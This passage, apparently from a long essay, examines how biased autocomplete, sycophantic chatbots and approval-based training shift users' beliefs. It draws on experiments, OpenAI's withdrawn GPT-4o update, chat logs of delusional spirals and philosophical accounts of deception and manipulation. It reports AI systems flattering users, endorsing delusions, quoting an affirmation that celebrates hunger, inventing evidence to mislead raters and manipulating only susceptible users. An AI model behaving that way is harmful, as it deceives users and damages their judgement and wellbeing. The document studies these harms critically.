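In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,506 Americans, who wrote a reply to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested text about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing. The researchers' software added a hidden instruction to the text it sent to the model. For one group, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for another, why it is bad.

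The first instruction was not enough when a participant argued firmly for the other side, because the model continued her argument. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before her latest sentence. Judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of the effect came from participants accepting the assistant's text, perhaps to finish sooner, but people who spent four to six minutes writing also leaned towards the assistant's side.

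The survey that followed is better evidence of what participants thought, because they answered it without the assistant. In the favourable group, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Researchers usually call effects of this size small. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on each shift is roughly 0.12 either way.

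Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They could therefore compare groups but not measure how much any one person's opinion had changed.

### The 2026 experiments

Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, and registered their plans in advance. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports that attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments and includes an interview with Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led them.

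In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without it. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

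In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made the suggestions, which leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. The researchers had measured participants' attitudes weeks earlier. People with the assistant moved towards the side it favoured, whereas people without it did not. So neither writing an essay on the subject nor the passing of a few weeks can explain the shift.

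Dolan puts the shift in the first experiment at nearly half a point on a five-point scale. This is equivalent to almost half the group moving one step each, for example from "not sure" towards yes. He gives no margin of error. If the three groups were equal in size and answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin would be about 0.15 points either way, and chance would be unlikely to explain the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects, and nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

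### Words offered as the user's own

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes a suggestion made to a participant who had typed "In my view." The assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The word "my" refers to the participant reading the suggestion, who is a real person. In a machine-written dating profile, "I" seems to refer to a stranger, and the profile misleads readers who believe that stranger exists. If the participant accepts the suggestion and posts the essay, she asserts the claim herself.

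Grice's man learns something from his friend's drawing because he takes the friend to be informing him, and Schwartz trusted ChatGPT partly as he would have trusted a colleague. The woman with the autocomplete doesn't have to think that anyone is informing her or being sincere. She can read the suggestion as something she might say and ask herself whether she agrees. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" (quoted in Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

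In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session on a similar tool. Many had accepted suggestions because they agreed with them, or at least saw nothing wrong with them. They felt in control because they could always delete the words, though they had no say in which ideas the tool showed them. One had started out neutral and could see that the finished text was not neutral, but was "fine with it".

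Some users seem to treat the assistant as an authority. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of participants whose view it favoured said it was knowledgeable and had expertise, although asking about expertise encourages people to think of it as a source. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees thought the suggestions sounded as if they were written by somebody who had researched the subject, and began accepting them without reading to the end. This is close to ordinary trust in a writer. Other interviewees considered only whether they agreed with a suggestion, and often used it in their essays if they did.

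### Explaining the shift

Williams-Ceci and colleagues included the list of arguments to test whether reading good arguments was enough to explain why participants changed their minds. The autocomplete moved attitudes further than the list did, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift, though they may explain much of it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, claimed no more than this. The later version adds that the influence is partly due to people putting biased views into their own writing.

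The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the two groups differed in more than what they wrote. One group could skim a list before starting, while the other saw suggestions right where they were looking, when they paused to think. Bhat and colleagues calculated from the 2023 records that suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of an average 250-second session. To separate the effect of attention from that of writing, researchers could show another group the same suggestions as they type but not let them accept any.

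Still, psychologists have long known that getting people to write in favour of something can change what they think of it. Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible reasons to Dolan. Someone who has argued against the death penalty may adjust her stated attitude so that it doesn't clash with her essay. She may instead work out what she thinks from what she wrote, as an onlooker would. Or the arguments for one side may be fresher in her mind when she reaches the survey. Williams-Ceci said the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

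In the first experiment, about 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions. According to Dolan, their attitudes shifted too, which seems to be evidence against any explanation based on writing. Williams-Ceci was less definite when she told him that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants. She could have meant only that the average still moved when the researchers counted them. If their attitudes had not shifted at all, the other 70% would have had to shift by about 0.7 of a point on average to produce an overall average of half a point. People who reject every suggestion may also differ from the rest to begin with, since in the 2023 experiment those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

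Even if the people who accepted no suggestions did change their minds, their own writing could be the reason, because a suggestion can affect what people write in their own words. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Another disliked the assistant's suggestions and argued against them, but still ended up writing about the subjects they raised. In 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 65% higher odds of writing about that topic, not counting any suggested text they accepted.

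That figure probably overstates the influence, because the model continues whatever the writer has begun, and someone who mentions loneliness is likely to get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, although this measure includes the suggestions they accepted as well as the text they wrote themselves.

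Users may also infer a social norm from autocomplete. They know it predicts what usually comes next, so they may take a suggestion as a sign of what most people think and move towards that view. The list of arguments does not rule this out, since a list doesn't look like a prediction of what people usually write. Jakesch and colleagues considered a related possibility, that participants went along with the assistant out of politeness, as they might with a person, but found little sign of this in participants' comments. Users may still be inferring a norm, but if that were the main cause, a warning that the suggestions were biased should weaken the effect.

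### Why warnings may have failed

The researchers had reason to hope that a warning would help, because few participants noticed the bias on their own. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants whose opinion matched the assistant's slant, and 30% of those whose opinion opposed it, said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. In the 2026 experiments, about three-quarters of participants given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

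In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither approach detectably reduced the shift in attitudes. Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped." The experiment divided 1,097 people between several groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a warning that removed most of the effect.

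Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT, which researchers had instructed to change their minds about an economic question. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first told people that its training data favoured the party they opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings also helped people working with an AI system that made recommendations.

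In both cases, people had an adviser they could distrust. But a user who has made a suggestion part of her own essay may no longer think of it as coming from the assistant, so a warning about the assistant may not lead her to reconsider it. Labelling a text as machine-written lowers readers' opinion of it, but would probably do little here for the same reason. This is a guess, though, because the warning about ChatGPT also named a political opponent, and that alone might explain why it worked better.

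### A bias that nobody chose

The suggestions in these experiments had no apparent speaker, but human intention was still involved. The researchers chose which side the assistant would favour, wrote the hidden instructions and, in 2023, added a second instruction when the first proved too weak. Naaman told Science News that the influence is "the subtlest of manipulations". If manipulation is defined as requiring intention, that description could fit someone who set up an assistant to sway its users, but not the assistant itself.

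The participants, however, saw only the suggestions, not the hidden instructions, and the same suggestions would presumably have shifted their attitudes just as much if the bias had been an accident of training. The researchers' intention only made the bias strong and consistent. Whether autocomplete can shift attitudes without anyone intending it to therefore depends largely on how biased an ordinary assistant is.

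Jakesch and colleagues warned that a language model might be "opinionated by accident", and there is evidence of unplanned bias. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 41 models survey questions about American policy, and all of them leaned towards the Democrats. In three families of models, most of the lean appeared only after developers had trained the base model further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. But when people discussed a policy with a model that had not been told to take a side, the researchers detected no change in their attitudes.

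That result concerns conversation, and autocomplete might work differently. The closest evidence comes from *AI suggestions homogenize writing toward western styles and diminish cultural nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), in which 118 people in India and the United States completed writing tasks with and without suggestions from a model that favoured Western norms. The suggestions made the Indian participants write in a more Western style, but this does not necessarily mean that their beliefs changed.

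To show that an unplanned bias can change attitudes, researchers would need an assistant that nobody had steered on the topic. Judges would need to find that its suggestions favoured one side more than people's unaided writing does. A comparison group should use the same assistant with balanced suggestions, so that any difference between the groups would come from the bias and not from autocomplete in general. The researchers should also measure attitudes well before the task and again after it, as in the second 2026 experiment.

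They would also need many more participants. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 15.7/d² people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, close to what Jakesch and colleagues found, that is about 390. If a milder, unplanned bias had a quarter of that effect, each group would need about 6,300.

Even a clear result would not show whether the bias was unplanned. A developer might have introduced it deliberately, or might have noticed it and decided to keep it. To rule this out, researchers would need records of how the company trained the model and what its staff knew about the bias.

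## A chatbot trained on users' approval

In spring 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. OpenAI then published some information about how it had trained the model and what its staff had expected.

### The update of April 2025

ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had launched the previous May and updated several times. OpenAI released a new version to users on 24 and 25 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating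 hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied some, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Because the user had asked for such affirmations, this is an example of harmful compliance as much as flattery.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more probable if they score well on several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving newer data and the chatbot's memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

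OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" implies that the model knew better than it let on, but neither statement offers evidence that it did.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had no instructions to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and they released the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

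By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems of this kind block future releases.

OpenAI's explanations of its own mistake include no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much each change contributed. The company had an interest in presenting the episode as an accident. But it also admitted that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had overruled its own testers, and it is unlikely to have invented either admission. OpenAI did not address in these statements whether users' beliefs changed, which probably depends in part on how agreement affects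 people over many conversations.

### How ratings reward an effect on the rater

A thumbs-up does not record why the user pressed it. Suppose someone shows a chatbot her plan to open a restaurant. She may approve of the response because it found a mistake in her budget or because it called her a visionary, and the training software receives the same signal either way. She will usually press the button soon after reading, long before she knows whether the restaurant can pay its rent.

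A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a new signal can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores a frank response at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.7. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have the remaining weight, the total rewards are:

frank: 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.3w

flattering: 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.2w

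The frank response scores higher whenever w is above 0.4. If developers lower w from 0.8 to 0.3, the flattering response scores higher, at 0.64 against 0.59.

Training can amplify even a lead as small as 0.05. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With d = 0.05 and β = 0.02, the odds rise about twelvefold. A model that flattered 10% of the time before training, and was otherwise frank, would flatter about 58% of the time afterward.

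Training can produce flattery without anyone making it a goal, as long as some users like it and their ratings count. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which of two responses people preferred. Raters also have limited time and knowledge, and an authoritative tone may lead them to approve answers they would otherwise have questioned. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions this as a possible explanation of why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

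### Experiments on training and misleading output

The GPT-4o update made several changes at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of user ratings. Experiments can measure the effect of a particular kind of training by comparing the same model before and after it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, had language models advise customers about products. When the models had no information about the feature a customer cared about, they implied that the product had it in about a fifth of cases before training on feedback, and in more than four-fifths afterwards. The researchers also compared what the models told customers with the probabilities they gave when answering a multiple-choice question about the same product. The two corresponded less closely after the training. Liang and colleagues call this growing indifference to truth "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense.

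In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could still catch a model's errors after such training. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for computer programs. Some of the trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The researchers had used a standard training procedure and had not asked for this behavior.

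Average ratings can hide the problem if only some users are susceptible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on the approval of users simulated by another language model. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded manipulative responses, the models learned to identify those users and behaved badly only with them. A test like OpenAI's, which used an average score from a small number of users, could easily miss this. But because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such responses.

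Training models to sound warm seems to be enough to make them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models on warm replies, without using ratings. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models became more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Training on cold replies had no such effect. So if users' ratings favour warmth, training on them may reduce accuracy even if no user prefers false answers.

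Training on approval can also make output more accurate. In OpenAI's first large-scale use of the method, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the trained models made things up in 21% of responses on tasks such as summarising a text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The raters were contractors whom OpenAI had selected and instructed, and they could compare a summary with the original, whereas Wen and colleagues' participants had a much harder task. The results are compatible if training on approval removes the errors that raters notice and keeps, or even favours, those they miss.

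### Fireflies that copy a mating signal

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their responses to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". Animals exploit one another's habits without planning anything, though the word "exploit" suggests a plan. For example, female *Photuris* fireflies copy the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to attract mates, and eat the *Photinus* males that fly towards them.

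Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that the predatory *Photuris* female is clearly deceiving the male she attracts, although she surely has no intention of giving him a false belief. Her flashing does, however, have a function. Females whose flashes brought in more males presumably ate better and left more offspring, so the effect on males helps to explain why *Photuris* females flash as they do today. Artiga and Paternotte therefore define a trait or behaviour as deceptive if its function is to misinform another creature and it succeeds in doing so.

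The definition has to separate deception from error. Tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, and sometimes they mistake something harmless for one. A mistaken call misinforms the other monkeys, but that isn't its function, since alarm calls exist because they were usually accurate. Subordinate capuchins also give deceptive alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and lets the callers get at the food. The mistaken and deceptive calls may sound the same, but they have different explanations.

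Many biologists instead require that deception benefit the deceiver and, in many versions, harm the deceived. Artiga and Paternotte reject this requirement. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with a rival and afterwards limped only when the rival was near. If the limp kept the rival from attacking, it deceived the rival, whether or not he lost anything by holding back. Among people, a white lie can benefit the person who hears it. The requirement matters for chatbots because a user may enjoy undeserved praise without being harmed by it.

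A later paper, *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023), describes deception as a kind of mimicry. A deceptive trait has the function of causing a false representation by partly copying something else, as a stick insect copies a twig. "Representation" here is broad enough to cover whatever goes on in a bird that overlooks the insect. Lies fit the same pattern, because a liar's sentence copies what an honest speaker would say if the sentence were true. Nobody need ever have said that honest sentence, so a new lie can still be a copy. Monarch and viceroy butterflies, by contrast, resemble each other without deceiving predators, since both taste unpleasant and a bird that avoids one is right to avoid the other.

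A functional account can cover people as well as fireflies, because a human utterance may get its function from the speaker's intention. In the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić writes that he had planned to treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and that Artiga and Paternotte's work helped change his mind.

### A recommendation algorithm and a lookalike

The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson developed a similar account of manipulation in *Manipulative Machines* (2022). They summarise it in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog, with the example of an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds a program to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest people. The program measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows Americans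 of all political views extreme right-wing videos calling for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are repelled but cannot stop watching.

Pepp and colleagues find it natural to say that at least the viewers who are repelled have been manipulated. The engineer did not intend this, since she expected the program to find videos that people were already interested in, and the program does not seem to have intentions. So they consider dropping intention from the definition and counting any influence on people's beliefs, emotions or desires as manipulation if it bypasses their rational decision-making.

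They reject this simple version because of a counterexample. Daniel has been sober for three months after leaving a relationship built on drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks a lot like his former partner, and he is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has influenced him without engaging his reason, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

According to Pepp and colleagues, the two cases differ in why the influence is there. The stranger's face looks the way it does for reasons unrelated to how Daniel would react to it, whereas the program shows the videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to. On the full account, a behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing rational decision and this tendency helps explain why the behaviour is present.

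One objection is that the program responds only to viewing time. It would have recommended the videos just as often if people had watched them after careful thought, so the watching, not the bypassing, explains the recommendations. Pepp and colleagues could answer that an explanation can include how an effect actually came about. A moth's colouring protects it because birds fail to see it. Natural selection would have favoured the colouring equally if it had protected the moth by making it taste bad, but the colouring is still for hiding the moth. By the same reasoning, if people in fact kept watching because they could not look away, that belongs in the explanation. Viewing times alone cannot show whether they did, so other evidence is needed.

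### Indifference to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk also understands manipulation functionally, but he doesn't think bypassing reason is the right test for it. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), he points out that people often accept what a trustworthy person tells them without deliberating, and that this isn't manipulation. Charm and peer pressure can be manipulative even when they don't seem to bypass anyone's reason.

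Klenk also argues that manipulation need not be hidden, contrary to a popular view. An estate agent can influence buyers by filling a house with the smell of fresh biscuits, even if they know what she is doing. A company can make a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they can see the obstacles.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) proposes that manipulation is influence that aims at some effect on a person, where the choice of means is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to that person. "Aim" here can mean function. YouTube's "watch next" feature, for example, has the function of keeping people watching, and it picks videos without regard to whether they show people good reasons to watch. Klenk calls this indifference. It resembles Frankfurt's bullshit, except that the manipulator is indifferent to whether people have good reasons rather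 than to whether a statement is true.

Good arguments can be manipulative on this view. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters sound reasons only because she has worked out that they win votes, and who would switch to scaremongering if that worked better. Whether this is manipulation is debatable, since the voters get what they need to decide well. Klenk himself says that the view still has to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative.

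Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition. They examine four features that a definition might use:

- incentive: the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training;
- intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective;
- covertness: the person does not know how the system is trying to influence her;
- harm: she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been.

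Their notion of intent does not require a mind. One test they discuss is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, so influence that a person recognises and accepts counts as persuasion, whereas Klenk's home buyers can be manipulated even when they are aware of the influence. Harm is hard to use as a criterion because people disagree about which changes in someone's views are harmful.

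Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent would include too much. A system that tries things at random during training may happen to do something covert and harmful that would earn a reward, and this accident would meet the other three conditions. Pepp and colleagues' account excludes the accident without requiring intent, because the behaviour's effect on people does not explain why it first occurred. If training rewards the behaviour and the system repeats it, the effect explains the repetition.

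### A base model and an approval-trained model

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it is a mimic in the everyday sense but not in Artiga and Paternotte's. Their mimics copy something because of the copy's effect on an observer, and no reader's reaction affects a base model's training. If the model continues a question about Australia with "The capital is Sydney", it does so because people have written that sentence, not because the sentence misleads. The error is closer to the capuchin's honest mistake than to the firefly's flash.

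Klenk's account leads to the same conclusion, because the model's training does not aim at any effect on a reader. Klenk wrote in 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet pursue goals other than predicting text. This claim was already out of date, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings from the start, and the claim fits the GPT-4o update even less well.

The base model might still inherit a function from the writers it imitates. Carroll and colleagues note that training text contains plenty of manipulation, in novels for example, and that models can learn to reproduce it. Copywriters kept using lines such as "Only three left in stock!" because they made people buy in a hurry. The lines therefore became common online, so a base model produces them when it continues a sales page. On Pepp and colleagues' account, the tendency to hurry people past their better judgment helps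 explain why such a line is in the output. A newborn's heart already has the function of pumping blood because it descends from hearts that pumped, and the advertising line seems to descend in a similar way from lines that hurried buyers.

Selection continues to act on hearts, whereas the base model would copy a common phrase just as faithfully if the phrase had never sold anything. Some philosophers of biology hold that a trait keeps a function only while recent selection maintains it, so the wings of flightless birds may have lost their ancestral function. The case for inherited function is therefore strongest where a stock phrase survives nearly intact and has its old effect on a new reader. It is weak for the model as a whole, which has also learned from dictionaries, recipes and letters of complaint. A model may combine sentences from many sources into an argument that no writer ever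 tested on anyone, and the argument as a whole then inherits no function, however persuasive it is.

When a chatbot is trained on users' approval, readers' reactions help determine what it outputs, which isn't true of the base model. Earning approval is therefore a function of the chatbot's praise, but the praise isn't necessarily deceptive in Artiga and Paternotte's sense. People can enjoy a compliment without believing it, and if that is why they approved of it, training didn't select the praise for misinforming them. The wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment are a clearer case of deception. Someone who is trying to judge whether an answer is correct approves of a wrong one because she has come to believe it. If ratings like hers shaped the model, training rewarded wrong answers because they produced false beliefs.

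Flattery fits the definitions of manipulation better. If users of the restaurant chatbot approved because praise made them feel good about a plan they had not thought through, Pepp and colleagues' condition is satisfied. Klenk's is too, since the praise is not explained by its showing the user her reasons for or against opening a restaurant. But "Good question!" or a neat layout could also meet both conditions, since users like them and they give no reasons, and few people would call them manipulative. Carroll and colleagues' criteria include incentive, covertness and intent. The model had an incentive to flatter, and its flattery was covert to some users, though many others noticed and complained. Whether it had intent is hard to say. If every user had suddenly come to hate flattery that weekend, the released model would presumably have kept flattering anyone who did not tell it to stop,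 until OpenAI changed it, because its behaviour adjusted to users' approval only through training and the staff who ran it.

### The case for requiring intention

Defenders of the traditional definitions can point out that functional accounts also cover crying babies. A baby's cry makes its parents get up before they have considered whether they should, and babies probably cry as they do because it has this effect. On Pepp and colleagues' account, the baby is therefore manipulating its parents. Some biologists would accept that, but "manipulating" is ordinarily a criticism, and people don't usually criticise babies for crying.

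If "manipulate" no longer implies a fault, calling a chatbot manipulative is a weaker claim than it appears, but if the word does imply a fault, the label seems to place that fault in a program that cannot be held responsible. Pepp and colleagues accept that the algorithm is the manipulator, but they want companies to take precautions before releasing one. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention can ask for the same precautions without calling the chatbot manipulative. Similarly, people can blame a brewery for negligence if its failure to clean its tanks poisons someone, without claiming that the beer intended harm.

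Even if manipulation requires intention, people can still be responsible for it without having planned it. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim, but may be reckless about how. OpenAI's managers intended to release a version that users would like. They knew that sycophancy was a risk, and they had heard that something felt off. Whether that amounts to recklessness depends on what they knew and how seriously they took it, which can't be determined from the training data.

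On Friday 25 April, OpenAI believed it had released an improvement, and by Sunday it knew it had not, although the model hadn't changed. If the company had then left the flattery in place because users liked it, most people would think worse of it, but a definition based on the function of the model's responses gives no reason to think so. Pepp and colleagues can reply that blame is a separate matter, and that someone who got the same bad advice about her restaurant on both days was influenced in the same way. The philosopher Christian Tarsney would judge the advice by its effect on her, regardless of function or intention.

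## Users drawn into delusions by agreement

Some people have talked to a chatbot for months and come to believe that it was conscious, or that together they had overturned physics. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the messages of 19 such people. GPT-4o wrote 81% of the replies for which the logs recorded the model.

### What the chat logs contain

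Nine of the 19 logs involve a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involve the idea that the chatbot is sentient. One participant came to believe in a method of seeing into the future after the chatbot gave a wrong explanation of some physics. When the participant decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot's reply was flattering. Another participant cited articles and other people's accounts that cast doubt on the chatbot's claims about itself, but its replies dismissed them. One participant died by suicide.

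The researchers found these people through journalists, a support group called the Human Line Project, and a survey for users who felt a chatbot had harmed them. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The remaining logs contain 391,562 messages, almost a third of them from one person's conversations.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might do, such as praise the user. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted every message, with the three preceding messages as context. To check the scores, three people judged each of 560 messages, 20 per code.

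| What the chatbot's message did | Share of its messages | Most human raters agreed with Gemini on |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 messages |
| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 messages |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 messages |
| Claimed or implied feelings or sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 messages |

The shares are averages across the 19 participants, so the person with the most messages counts no more than anyone else. Pooling all the messages would raise the figure for feelings and sentience to about 24%.

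The figure for grand significance is much less reliable than the others. This code covers claims that the user has a destiny or that an idea will change the world. The three raters never all agreed that a message was an example. If the majority's judgments on the 13 messages are typical, the true share is nearer 12% than 37.5%, though that is a small sample.

The figure for praise is sounder but harder to interpret. It includes remarks such as "You're on the right track", which are common in ordinary chats. Moore and colleagues studied only people who reported harm, so they could not show whether these chatbots flattered users more than usual, or how often flattery leads to delusions.

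### Why agreement looks like evidence

Suppose a user has an idea about physics and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is right. She describes it to a physicist who, with invented numbers, agrees with 80% of the good ideas he hears and 40% of the bad ones. If he agrees with hers, the odds that it is right double. Now suppose she gets ten agreeing replies from a chatbot and treats each one as separate evidence of this strength. The odds start at 1 to 9 and double ten times:

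(1/9) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 114

Odds of 114 to 1 are a probability of about 99%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was right, each reply should have multiplied the odds by 1, leaving her probability at 10%.

Agreement from a human adviser counts as evidence because the adviser might have disagreed. Most people have colleagues who sometimes tell them they are wrong, so they are used to learning something from agreement. A user who expects the same from a chatbot that always agrees will become more confident for no good reason. She also makes the mistake of counting ten replies from one source as ten separate opinions, when even an honest expert who repeated his verdict ten times would not have given her ten times the evidence.

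A chatbot can also agree with users through the examples it chooses. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". After each guess, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Participants made three guesses and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100.

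When the researchers told the chatbot to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8, 10, 12, only 8.4% of participants found the rule, yet confidence rose by 9.5 points on average. When it showed sequences of even numbers chosen at random, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. With no instructions about which sequences to show, the chatbot did about as badly as when it was told to confirm guesses, with 5.9% of participants finding the rule and confidence rising by 5.4 points.

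The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits the rule, so a chatbot can mislead people in this way without showing them anything false. Compliments seem to have mattered less than the choice of examples. When the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel intelligent but gave it no instructions for choosing sequences, 11.8% of people found the rule.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that if a chatbot draws its examples from each user's own hypothesis, users grow more confident but, as a group, get no closer to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 people favour "goes up by two" and 30 favour "even numbers". After seeing examples that fit their own guesses, about 70 will still favour the first rule and 30 the second, but nearly all will be surer than before.

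The experiment shows that selected examples can make people overconfident, but a mistaken guess about even numbers is very different from a delusion. It lasted only about five minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the answer.

### A model of the spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a computer simulation to see where many rounds of agreement might lead. The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts out giving each possibility a 50% chance. Each round of conversation has four steps.

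1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true view and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
3. The chatbot picks a reply. With probability π, it gives whichever reply will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and makes up a fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
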